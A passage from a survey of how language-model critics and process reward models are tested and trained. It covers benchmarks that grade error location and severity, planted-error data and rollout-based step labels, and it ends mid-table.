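A critic can point to the right step for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) therefore compares the critic's description of an error with an expert's. Its solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. Some of the flaws are models' own mistakes. Experts wrote others and checked a third group, which models had introduced on request. A Claude model judges whether the two descriptions match, and it could favour certain styles of explanation.

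Recchia and colleagues score critics' verdicts of correct or flawed using F1 with correct solutions as the positive class, which favors lenient critics. When half the solutions are correct, a critic that accepts every solution scores 0.67, so the best result of 0.80 on graduate-level science questions is less impressive than it looks. The best critic on those questions described the error correctly in 69% of flawed solutions. GPT-4o did about as well as several other models on the verdict but was clearly worse than them at describing the error.

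On medical questions, the best critic scored 0.94 for verdicts and 80% for descriptions, compared with 0.55 and 34% for a single clinician. Several clinicians set the labels together, and they might have done better than the single clinician. In Lojban the best model and the human expert both described about 87% of the errors correctly.

The hardest material was a set of arguments that each reached the right verdict on a computer program but gave the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. If experts match each other's descriptions that rarely, some of the labels must be debatable.

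### Markers who disagree about the step

The physics test by Yeadon and colleagues uses the newest solvers and critics. It has 237 traces on 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions. Physicists marked 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 traces are clean, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer but a reasoning error. The lead author's judgement decided 16 of those 24.

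The physicists and the models agreed on whether a trace contained an error 79.3% of the time, but when both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time. In an earlier pilot, six people marked the same 18 traces. Pairs of markers agreed on the exact step in 43.4% of cases and to within one step in 64.3%, so a fair part of the disagreement was about neighbouring steps. If one step sets up a wrong assumption and the next turns it into a false equation, markers could reasonably call either one the first error. The solvers were told to write one logical operation per step, but they still decided where each step ended.

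Without a reference answer, Claude Fable 5 accepted 96.1% of the clean traces and rejected 72.6% of the flawed ones, for a harmonic mean of about 83%. It had also accidentally helped settle about three of the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 82.2% and rejected 76.9%, for a mean of about 79%. Kimi K3, which ran with little thinking to save money, accepted 89.9% but rejected only 38.9%, for a mean of about 54%. On average, the eight critics identified the exact step in only 26.1% of flawed traces. This rose to 38.2% on the 19 traces where the physicists and the models had both picked the step in the final label. Ambiguous labels may explain some of the failures, but not most of them.

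Yeadon and colleagues also tested critics that were given the correct answer. The ordinary average of the two rates rose from 63.7% to 79.6%, but the improvement in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers, where detection rose by 30 points. On the 24 traces with a right answer and a reasoning error, detection fell by 8 points, though with so few traces this change can't be distinguished from zero. A rule that rejects a trace whenever its answer differs from the reference would average 88.8%, but it would catch none of these 24 traces because it ignores the reasoning.

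They then gave seven critics false reference answers. When the false reference matched a trace's wrong conclusion, rejections fell by 66 points compared with the true answer. In 55% of the 177 cases where a critic had earlier found the exact error unaided, it now passed the trace. When a false reference contradicted a clean trace, rejections rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new objections blamed a step before the conclusion, which means the critics invented errors to explain the mismatch. Critics could easily be given false references by accident, since 16 of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely had a faulty reference answer.

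### When a false start counts as an error

The pilot's markers disagreed most over exploratory reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues decided that a solver may try an approach and drop it without penalty, but that any false claim made along the way is an error, even if the solver later corrects it or nothing depends on it. For example, a solver who applies conservation of energy and then abandons it has made an error only if they applied it incorrectly.

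Under this rule, a single word can decide whether a passage counts as exploration or as an error. A solver working out Mira's bill might write, "Suppose the discount is £2 off each pen. Then the bill is £6, but the offer is £2 off the order, so the bill is £16." This counts as exploration. If the solver had begun "The discount is £2 off each pen" and then corrected itself, the trace would contain an error, although the reasoning is much the same.

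Eight of the errors in traces with right answers were exploratory or later repaired. In one case, the solver claimed that a quantity was 1, but several steps later calculated that it was d and continued correctly. Excluding all eight would lower the share of right-answer traces with an error from 16% to 10%.

The strict rule is practical because forgiving an abandoned error means deciding what the rest of the argument depends on, which Yeadon and colleagues considered a less reliable judgement than whether a claim is false. But long traces contain many dead ends. He and colleagues found that about 68% of the reflections in their traces were useless, and a critic that reports every slip in them may make the one that matters hard to find. It seems better to record separately whether a claim is false and whether anything later relies on it. DeltaBench comes close, because its markers labelled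 each section for usefulness as well as correctness. Hard2Verify largely avoids the problem, because its solvers were writing up finished proofs.

### How current the scores are

Most of these scores come from old critics, so a low score from 2024 or 2025 is poor evidence of what the best critics miss now. The newest models in the original DeltaBench results date from early 2025. The newest in FindTheFlaws are o3 and Claude Opus 4, from April and May 2025. The best critic in the original Hard2Verify results is GPT-5, from August 2025, and *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (June 2026) repeats those figures for GPT-5. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has since used the newer but small GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify. Yeadon and colleagues' critics include models from 2026, but stronger ones have followed. By October 2026, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026)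 was using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 as checkers in a different kind of test.

### What a location leaves out

When a test accepts only the first error, a critic gets the same credit for finding a harmless slip as for finding a fatal one. In the physics traces, the eight critics caught on average 88% of the errors that undermined the main argument, but only about 45% of the repaired or exploratory errors and the false side claims. Critics may therefore be better at finding serious errors than their location scores imply, but the evidence is weak because the 88% figure comes from only two traces. Researchers can check this directly with a test that labels fatal and minor errors separately, like that of Kong and colleagues.

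None of these tests measures whether a critic helps in training. The closest is Tyen and colleagues' repair experiment, which used the marked locations to improve individual answers but left the solver unchanged. The traces in a test are also fixed, while a solver in training changes in response to its critic and may start to make more of the errors the critic misses.

A critic with a better location score does not necessarily give better rewards either. A critic that accepts every correct solution and rejects every flawed one, but always names the step after the first error, would score zero on ProcessBench. It would still give perfect pass-or-fail rewards for whole solutions.

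## Labels and tests that grade how serious an error is

Most of the tests in the previous section either stop at the first error or count all errors alike. Neither practice helps much to explain why a solution failed if many of its errors are harmless, as most seem to be in long traces. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to link each step of a trace to the earlier steps it builds on, and to judge whether each step was correct. In the traces of three reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had dropped that approach. Another 6.0% fed into a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

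The 79.6% may be too high. The automatic links had an F1 score of only 0.65 when compared with hand-drawn ones, and a missed link can make an error look unused. The true share would have to be much lower, though, for most errors to matter.

### The argument over first-error labels

Critics can learn to assume that nothing after an error has value. Training data for scalar critics has usually left out everything after the first error in a flawed solution. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three such critics on solutions that all ended in the right answer. Some were flawless, while others contained an error that the solver later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judged 98% of the flawless solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones correct. The figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd.

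A self-corrected solution does contain an error, so whether those rejections are mistakes depends on the convention. Yang and colleagues propose labelling a later step wrong if it builds on the error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. Steps 4 and 5 of the pen solution would be wrong under this rule. If step 4 had instead been "No, it is £2 off the order, so the bill is £16", it would be right.

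Yeadon and colleagues doubted that markers could reliably trace an error's consequences, and they also decided against marking the step most responsible for the final answer. Their pilot gives some support for keeping labels simple. Pairs of markers agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a trace contained an error. The markers also rated each trace's coherence and named the type of error, but the researchers dropped both questions. Markers gave the same coherence rating 92.2% of the time, and two error types covered 74.5% of the answers.

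The annotators in Lee and colleagues' study had less trouble deciding which steps depend on which. They worked separately on 31 traces, and their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four were authors of the paper using their own scheme, so other annotators might do worse. Still, their agreement makes Yeadon and colleagues' worry seem less decisive.

### Marking proofs up to the first fatal error

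Kong and colleagues grade errors by seriousness in VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests critics. The circle proof described earlier comes from this test, which has 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. To leave out easy cases, the researchers ran an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, several times on each candidate proof and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied.

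Experts with doctoral-level training then read each proof from beginning to end. They recorded the step numbers of the first fatal error and any minor errors before it, along with an explanation and suggested corrections. Fatal errors include proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient. Minor errors include notation slips, small algebra mistakes and small omitted justifications.

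The experts did not have to record anything after the first fatal error, because the proof had already failed by then. This is effectively still a first-error rule, except that minor errors no longer end the search. The labels are enough to judge whether the proof holds, but someone repairing it could fix the marked fatal error and then run into an unmarked one.

While they worked, the experts also saw models' assessments and proposed error locations. They were instructed not to trust this output, but it may still have influenced their labels.

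### Scoring the verdict and the reasons

A critic in this test reads the problem and the proof, writes an assessment and lists the errors it finds. One score counts the critic's reasons and the error locations as well as the verdict. To compute it, gpt-oss-120b compares the critic's list with the experts' notes. This is a form of meta-verification, which checks whether the reported errors are real and justify the verdict. On this comparison, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

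Critics can earn partial credit. A critic that rejects a proof gets 1 point if it finds the first fatal error and every minor error before it, and invents no significant errors. It gets 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses minor ones or invents a few, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal error. The table shows six of the eleven critics, with all figures in percentages.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Harmonic mean | Flawed proofs rejected, weighted by reasons | Harmonic mean with reasons |
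|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 46.4 |

Across all eleven models, counting the reasons lowers the true negative rate by 12.3 points on average and the harmonic mean by 9.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then has the best harmonic mean at 65.1, practically level with GPT-5.5-xhigh at 64.9. Stronger models have since come out.

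The partial credit makes it hard to tell how often a critic was right for the wrong reason. A critic that rejected every flawed proof for the wrong reason would still score 50% on flawed proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh earned about 0.75 points for each flawed proof it rejected (55.1 ÷ 73.3). It could have found the fatal error every time and missed some minor ones, or it could have written a perfect critique half the time and missed the fatal error the other half, which would make it a very different critic to learn from.

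The test also doesn't require critics to grade errors. They get full credit for finding a fatal error whether or not they call it fatal, so a critic loses no points for presenting a sign error and an error that invalidates the whole argument as equally serious. VerifierBench therefore measures detection, even though its labels are graded by severity.

### Strict critics and lenient ones

GPT-5.5-xhigh and Intern-S2-Preview-35B fail in nearly opposite ways. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 flawed ones, while Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones. (Intern-S2-Preview-35B was at a disadvantage, because the researchers had picked proofs it was unsure about.)

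Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 95 wrong rejections to excessive strictness about small matters, such as conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and notation. For example, one critic rejected a valid stability argument because the argument used a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation.

Some of this strictness may come from the test. The prompt tells critics to accept a claim only if the proof justifies it adequately, and to judge conservatively where the justification is thin. The experts also make a fine distinction between a "small omitted justification", which is a minor error, and an omitted "conventional" step, which is not an error. One minor error is enough for a proof to count as incorrect. Critics that draw this distinction differently may assess the mathematics correctly and differ from the experts only on how much a proof has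 to spell out.

On a subset of 91 proofs, all for qualifying-exam problems, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted only 53.3% of the valid ones. Across the eleven models, those that were better at writing proofs for the same problems tended to reject more of the flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order) but accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). Skill at proving was therefore a weak predictor of a critic's harmonic mean.

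GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 flawed proofs, of which 51 contained an unjustified leap, 14 an incomplete argument, and 11 a reference to the wrong earlier step. It is hard to call a wrong reference fatal when the mathematics is right. Kong and colleagues classify the errors by type, not seriousness, so it isn't clear how many of the 112 proofs had a fatal error. That number is probably the most useful one for supervision, and their labels would be enough to calculate it.

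### Harm to a learner

VerifierBench, DeepSeekMath-V2's three-level score, and OSVerify's split between minor and substantial errors all grade errors by their effect on the solution. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead grades them mainly by what a model would learn from training on the trace. A fatal error teaches a false rule or fact, such as a wrong formula, that would carry over to other problems. A major error is significant but local, like a single arithmetic mistake or a misread figure. A minor error is a small imprecision that doesn't affect the outcome. The "neutral" label marks a difference in approach or style that is not a flaw.

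An error's grade may not match how much it harms the solution. Taking £2 off every pen gives Mira the wrong change, but it is probably only a major error on this scale because it misreads a single offer. Suppose another solver correctly gets £4 but adds that £2 off is always better than 10% off. That is true for an £18 bill but false for any bill above £20. The remark fits the definition of a fatal error even though it does not harm the solution.

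However, the scale does not purely measure effects on learning, because the prompt requires critics to give any step that builds on an error the same grade as the error. If a solver uses a wrong formula and then subtracts correctly, the subtraction is graded fatal too, although it teaches nothing false. Wang and colleagues also did not train a model on the graded traces, so the predicted harm is untested.

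Reasoning Jury is a group of critics that read a trace separately and list its defects, each with step numbers, an explanation, a grade and quoted evidence. Another model then merges the lists, or the critics debate them. On Hard2Verify's every-step task, three copies of gpt-oss-120b reached a harmonic mean of 82.3 after debate, compared with 67 to 69 for each copy alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 at more than six times the cost, and GPT-5.4 scored 83.9. Most of the gain seems to come from pooling the critics' findings. Taking every step that any critic had flagged did better than debate in two of the six groups tested. A majority vote missed many errors because the critics seldom flagged the same steps.

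These scores don't measure whether the grades are accurate, because they count minor, major and fatal errors alike as "wrong". The evidence for the grades is indirect. A jury of four open models examined 1,920 solutions by one solver to problems from AIME 2026. Solutions with right answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while those with wrong answers averaged 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. Fatal defects therefore track wrong answers more closely than defects in general do. But the jury could see the final response and could presumably solve many of the problems, so it may have called a defect fatal because it knew the answer was wrong.

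Wang and colleagues then had the solver retry the 877 solutions in which the jury had found a real defect. The solver got 71.2% right when given only the step numbers and 76.2% when also given the explanations and grades. With the added information, it corrected 181 wrong answers instead of 146, and changed 18 right answers to wrong ones instead of 27. The explanations and grades always came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The explanations seem the more likely cause of the improvement, because they tell the solver what to change.

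### Cost to a reader

Some faults waste the reader's time without harming the answer or the argument. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) includes these in a test of 6,216 solutions, most of which GPT-4o made by planting faults in correct solutions. The test has three categories. Simplicity covers redundant steps and reasoning that loops back to an earlier point. Soundness covers false claims, contradictions and methods that don't apply. Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements, along with correct alternative solutions that a critic should accept.

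These are types of error, not levels of seriousness. A missing condition may invalidate one solution but be trivial in another. Even circularity varies. In PRMBench, it means a detour that returns to an earlier step, while in Kong and colleagues' error analysis it means assuming what the proof is supposed to establish.

Human volunteers scored 81.0 on simplicity, and the best model at the time scored 66.2. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 73.9 on soundness but scored 50.4 on redundant steps, which is about chance. The low score may not be much of a failing, because a critic trained to mark wrong steps isn't trained to mark steps that are true but unnecessary.

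In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four smaller and mostly newer models on 200 items from each category. Each model located the first error in 71–77% of soundness items. Three did worst on sensitivity, at 48–59%, so simplicity is no longer consistently the hardest category.

One of PRMBench's own examples shows the problem with using a single label for both false and useless steps. A solver needs a product of sines, tries the formula for a sum of sines instead, and still gives the right answer, 1/8. The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but the first false calculation is in step 12. In step 14, the solver correctly notes that the sum formula didn't help. Step 9 only states that formula, and states it correctly, yet a critic that accepts the step loses credit.

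Song and colleagues also used seven scalar critics to choose the best of eight solutions to each problem. The critics' PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5, but their accuracy in picking a right answer ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, and the two rankings were unrelated. The accuracies are so close that the ranking by accuracy may be mostly noise, but the results give no evidence that recognising more kinds of fault made a critic better at choosing answers.

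### Whether people agree on the grades

Nobody has shown that experts grade errors consistently in any of these schemes. Kong and colleagues report how well gpt-oss-120b agrees with the experts, but not how often two experts gave an error the same grade. When an expert was unsure whether something was a fatal error, a minor error or not an error, the case went to further discussion. This may have improved the labels, but it doesn't show how often experts were unsure. Wang and colleagues had no human grades to compare with, and they say they did not test whether the severity labels are accurate. For PRMBench, five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the planted changes reasonable, but nobody graded how serious the changes were.

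The closest measurements of annotator agreement are for simpler judgements. In *GRACE*, which tests reasoning over a supplied document, pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was faithful to the document and 0.75 on the type of error. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) is closer to grading seriousness, because its annotators had to pick out the critical error in records of AI agents at work. Agreement on the step was 0.91 for one set of tasks and 0.67 for another with longer records and more code. Models had labelled the records beforehand, which may have raised the annotators' agreement.

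Those figures suggest that people can often agree on which error made a solution fail. Grading is probably harder, because annotators also have to decide how serious an error must be to count as fatal rather than minor. As Mira's bill shows, they also have to decide whether to judge an error by its effect on the solution or on whoever learns from it.

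## Planted errors and automatically estimated step labels

Training a critic takes far more labelled solutions than testing one. At DeltaBench's price of about $15 a trace, expert marking of the 860,000 solutions in one training set described below would have cost about $13 million. Developers have two main ways to get step labels without an expert reading every step. They can plant an error in a correct solution, so that they already know where it is, or they can use rollout labels, which come from finishing a solution many times from each step. (A critic can also learn to score steps from outcome labels alone.)

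### Planting an error

To plant an error, the developer starts with a correct trace and picks a type of error and a step where it could occur. A model or program rewrites that step, and a filter removes the failed attempts. The correct trace for Mira's bill is 6 × 3 = 18, 18 − 2 = 16, 20 − 16 = 4. To plant a misread condition, a model could change the second step to "£2 off each pen, so 18 − 12 = 6". If it left the last step alone, a critic could catch the error by noticing that no earlier step produces the 16. The model should therefore recompute the later steps too, which gives £14. The developer already knows that the label is a misread condition at step 2. People can also plant errors, as they did with the bugs used to train OpenAI's CriticGPT.

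In an early example, *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) planted errors using simple rules. For maths word problems the trace was an equation, and a program changed a number or changed or deleted an operator. Because each change was known, the program could also write the critique from a template, such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". Logic puzzles and short moral stories had their own error types, including missing links and contradictions. The critic's feedback raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on SVAMP, a set of school word problems, from 67.1% to 70.6% with no change to GPT-3.5 itself. A small model trained to use feedback improved more, from 34.1% to 47.2% correct equations. But during that training the feedback came from an oracle with access to the correct equation, so the trained critic accounts for only part of that gain.

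In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) used a language model to plant six types of error: contradicting the question, contradicting an earlier step, ignoring an instruction, miscalculating, misstating a real-world fact and making up a fact. A model first checked whether a step could contain the chosen type of error, since a step with no arithmetic can't contain a calculation error. Llama-3-70B then wrote the flawed step, given instructions and two examples. From 700 solved problems in each of two maths collections, they built 12,000 examples per collection and trained six scalar critics, one for each type of error.

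The six critics together picked a right answer 58% of the time when choosing among 64 solutions to each problem in MATH, the harder collection. A single critic trained on the same data with plain right-or-wrong labels scored 54%, and a majority vote scored 48%. The six critics' advantage may come from having six models rather than from naming the type of error, because a single critic that Li and colleagues trained to name all six types also scored 54%. They think this critic did worse than the six because it tended to answer "no error", since any given type appears in only a few steps.

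One of their examples suggests that even six specialist critics can miss errors. The problem is about a box with edges of 5, 7 and 11. The critics catch step 7, where the solver copies a 5 as an 11, but they give a high score to step 6, where the solver computes 2 × 5 × 7 as 74.

### Groups of flawed traces

In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) use planted errors to train a critic that grades whole traces, then use the critic to train a solver. They start with 3,000 grade-school maths problems and 3,000 programming problems, and remove the final answer or code from each reference trace, leaving only the reasoning. A model then plants seven types of error for each subject. The maths types are arithmetic slips, wrong operations, dropped cases, confused units, unsupported jumps, stopping at an intermediate value, and filler with no mathematical content. The programming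 types are wrong algorithms, missing edge cases, off-by-one errors, false invariants (claims about what stays true while a program runs), plans too slow for the input, vague plans, and irrelevant explanations.

The prompts ask for small changes that keep most of the original wording. In maths, the model may change one to four places and must carry the error through the later steps to a different answer. Filters remove empty, very short and near-duplicate traces, and any that reveal code. Each of the 6,000 problems in the final set has its correct trace and at least four flawed ones.

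The rule about different answers is a strange choice for a paper with this title. Under this rule, the flawed maths traces are all meant to lead to wrong answers, so the critic gets no planted examples of bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. A critic could do well on this data by solving the problem and checking whether the trace is heading towards the same answer.

Another model grades every trace from 0 to 10 on five criteria. For maths these are understanding of the problem, choice of strategy, coherence, calculation and support for the answer. This grader sees the correct answer, but the critic does not. The critic learns to predict the five grades and an overall score, and its output s combines them. Its training minimizes

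L = L_grades + 0.5 × L_overall + 0.7 × L_rank, with L_rank = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s⁺ − s⁻)))

L_grades and L_overall measure how far the predictions are from the grader's scores, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the critic's scores for a better and a worse trace of the same problem. L_rank is 0.69 if both traces get 0.6, and falls to 0.47 if the better one gets 0.9 and the worse one gets 0.4. Traces of the same problem share most of their wording, so the critic can't rank them correctly just by giving high scores to easy problems or fluent prose.

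In the second stage, a model called the planner writes only the reasoning, and a second model, the executor, turns it into an answer or a program. Training changes the planner and leaves the executor fixed. The planner's reward is

0.5 × V + 0.5 × s × u

where V is 1 if the executor's result is correct and 0 otherwise. The uplift, u, is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. Suppose the critic scores a trace 0.9, and the executor succeeds three times out of three with the trace but only once in three without it. Then u is 0.67 and the reward is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the executor would have succeeded every time anyway, the same trace earns 0.5. (When a trace makes the executor worse, u is negative, and the formula oddly takes more away from a highly rated trace than from a poorly rated one.)

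The full reward raised three small planners' average accuracy by 2.0 to 2.6 points on programming and by 0.8 to 4.5 points on maths, compared with rewarding V alone. Qwen2.5-7B had the 4.5-point gain, about two-fifths of which came from SVAMP, where its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 89.7%.

It isn't clear that the critic produced these gains. In programming tests with Qwen2.5-7B, V alone gave 52.3% and the full reward gave 54.9%. Adding the critic's score without multiplying it by the uplift gave 51.6%, slightly worse than having no critic. Han and colleagues explain that a trace can read well and still be too abstract for the executor to use. But no test keeps the uplift and drops the critic, so the uplift may account for the whole gain. The differences are also small. Estimating the uplift from five trials instead of three lowered the result by 1.7 points. Han and colleagues attribute this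 drop to over-smoothing, but it could just as well be noise.

### Do critics trained on planted errors find natural ones?

A critic trained on planted errors might learn to recognise signs that an error was planted instead of recognising bad reasoning. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for false statements in model output, warns that performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones.

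Planted errors seem easier to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve models review the same 42 hardware designs, once with a bug from a model's own attempt and once with a bug made by changing a single operation. They missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. They also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs, a problem that adding more planted bugs would not help measure. The reviewers had not been trained on planted bugs, so the result is mainly a warning about using such bugs in tests.

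The most worrying training result comes from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku, using traces in which each planted error is followed by an admission of the mistake and a correction. One model then recognised 94% of planted sudoku errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, another recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. In the best case, recognition fell from 100% for planted errors to 78% for natural ones.

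Given 10,000 tries at each of 100 natural errors, the planting program reproduced at least 95% of them exactly, so lack of variety can't explain the multiplication results. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context in a way that planted ones don't. A plausible reason is that a model makes errors where the wrong step looks likely to it, and so is least likely to notice them. If so, a separate critic should have less trouble, unless the same wrong steps look likely to it too. The models tested here had a harder task than a critic's because they were continuing traces that contained errors typical of models like themselves.

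The evidence from separate critics is better, though modest. On ChatGPT solutions marked by experts, Li and colleagues found that their critics, trained on planted errors, detected contradictions of the question with an F1 score of 0.53, against 0.39 for a critic trained on human step labels. This shows that training on planted errors can help a critic detect natural ones. It doesn't show that planted errors work better than human labels, because the critic trained on human labels had far less training data.

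Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, plant errors more carefully. They build a chain of logical deductions, corrupt one step, use a symbolic prover to check that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and recompute every later step. Training on 20,000 examples raised a Llama 3.1 8B critic's ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2, although none of the examples was mathematical. With 5,000 examples the score reached only 10.0, so more data might raise it further. The critic trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5, but it used a maths-specialised base model and maths training data.

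Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, let the planted errors adapt to the critic. One model rewrites correct steps as wrong ones, the critic tries to catch them, and each earns a reward when the other loses. To check that a rewritten step is wrong, they have a solver continue from both versions. They keep the pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewrite. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. Its training had started with human-labelled steps, so the planted errors supplemented natural ones, which seems safer than replacing natural errors altogether.

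### Labels from repeated continuations

The check in *SPC* is a strict form of rollout labelling, which needs only a problem's final answer. A model, called the completer, continues a solution N times from a given step. If K of the continuations reach the right answer, the two usual labels are

soft label = K ÷ N

hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a completer continues the flawed pen solution eight times from each step, with these results:

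| Continuing after | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | What a marker would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | no error |
| Step 2 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | minor error |
| Step 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | fatal error |
| Step 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | valid arithmetic on a wrong figure |

After step 3, one continuation returns to the offer and correctly applies the discount to the whole order. That one recovery is enough to give step 3 a hard label of 1, so the first step labelled wrong is step 4, even though its arithmetic is correct. The soft label falls sharply at step 3, where the error is.

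Eight continuations is also a very small sample. If the true chance of success after step 3 is one in eight, all eight will fail about 34% of the time, and the hard label will be 0 instead of 1. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) recommends training on the count of successes and trials, because the ratio alone doesn't show how little evidence there is. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes from theory that positive labels are least reliable when they rest on only a few successes.

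Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made this method popular in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and labelled about 440,000 solutions using eight continuations per step. When they also labelled 160 grade-school steps by hand, hard labels from four continuations matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell as they added continuations, as expected for a label that needs only one success. If the chance of recovering from a bad step is 1%, at least one of 8 continuations will succeed 8% of the time, but at least one of 64 will succeed 47% of the time. Still, critics trained on these labels beat outcome reward models by 1.7 to 4.1 points when choosing among 256 solutions to MATH problems.

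Continuing from every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces it with OmegaPRM, a method that finds the first error by binary search. OmegaPRM continues from the middle of a flawed solution. If any continuation succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and if none does, it moves to the first half. In the paper's example, a quarter of the continuations succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6 and none succeeds after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. With k continuations per check and M steps, this takes about k × log₂ M continuations instead of k × M. For 16 steps and k = 8, that is 32 instead of 128.

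OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations and searches them for errors. It prioritises those that fail from a point where most others succeed, since they contain mistakes the model could have avoided. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way. But a lucky recovery can mislead the search. If it checked the pen solution after step 3, it would move on to steps 4 and 5 because one of the eight continuations succeeded, and it would never find the misread discount.

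### A chance of success is not correctness

*SCAN* (2025) points out that a critic trained on rollout labels learns to predict how likely the completer is to reach the right answer. This can differ from whether the step is correct. A completer that always forgets discounts would fail every time after step 1 of the pen solution, so 6 × 3 = 18 would be labeled "wrong". A very good completer might recover every time after step 3, so the misread offer would be labeled "correct". A stronger completer makes the first kind of labeling error rarer and the second more common.

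In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of several reasoning models. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases even though the trace never corrected the error and ended at a wrong conclusion. Rollout labels would count all these recoveries as successes.

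Models recovered from natural errors much less often. When a model's own trace ended at a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right at most about 11% of the time. This probably exaggerates the difference, because models make natural errors mostly on problems they find hard. But it fits the other evidence that planted errors are easier to notice, and it suggests that rollout labels are less misleading for natural errors than the planted cases imply.

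Labelling each step by its advantage, the change it makes in the chance of success, may help. In the pen example, the chance drops most at step 3, where the discount is misread. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, a critic trained on ordinary rollout labels averaged 27.7 on ProcessBench, and one trained on labels of this kind averaged 36.6, which is still low.

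### Rollout, model and human labels compared

The most informative comparison is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained four scalar critics of the same size, each on a different set of labels. Two sets used rollouts, one from Math-Shepherd and one covering 860,000 of the team's own solutions. For the third, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the steps of the team's 860,000 solutions. The fourth was PRM800K, which humans labeled. The table gives harmonic means on ProcessBench, followed by average accuracy when each critic chose the best of eight solutions on seven other tests.

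| Labels | Solutions | Grade school | MATH | Olympiad | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

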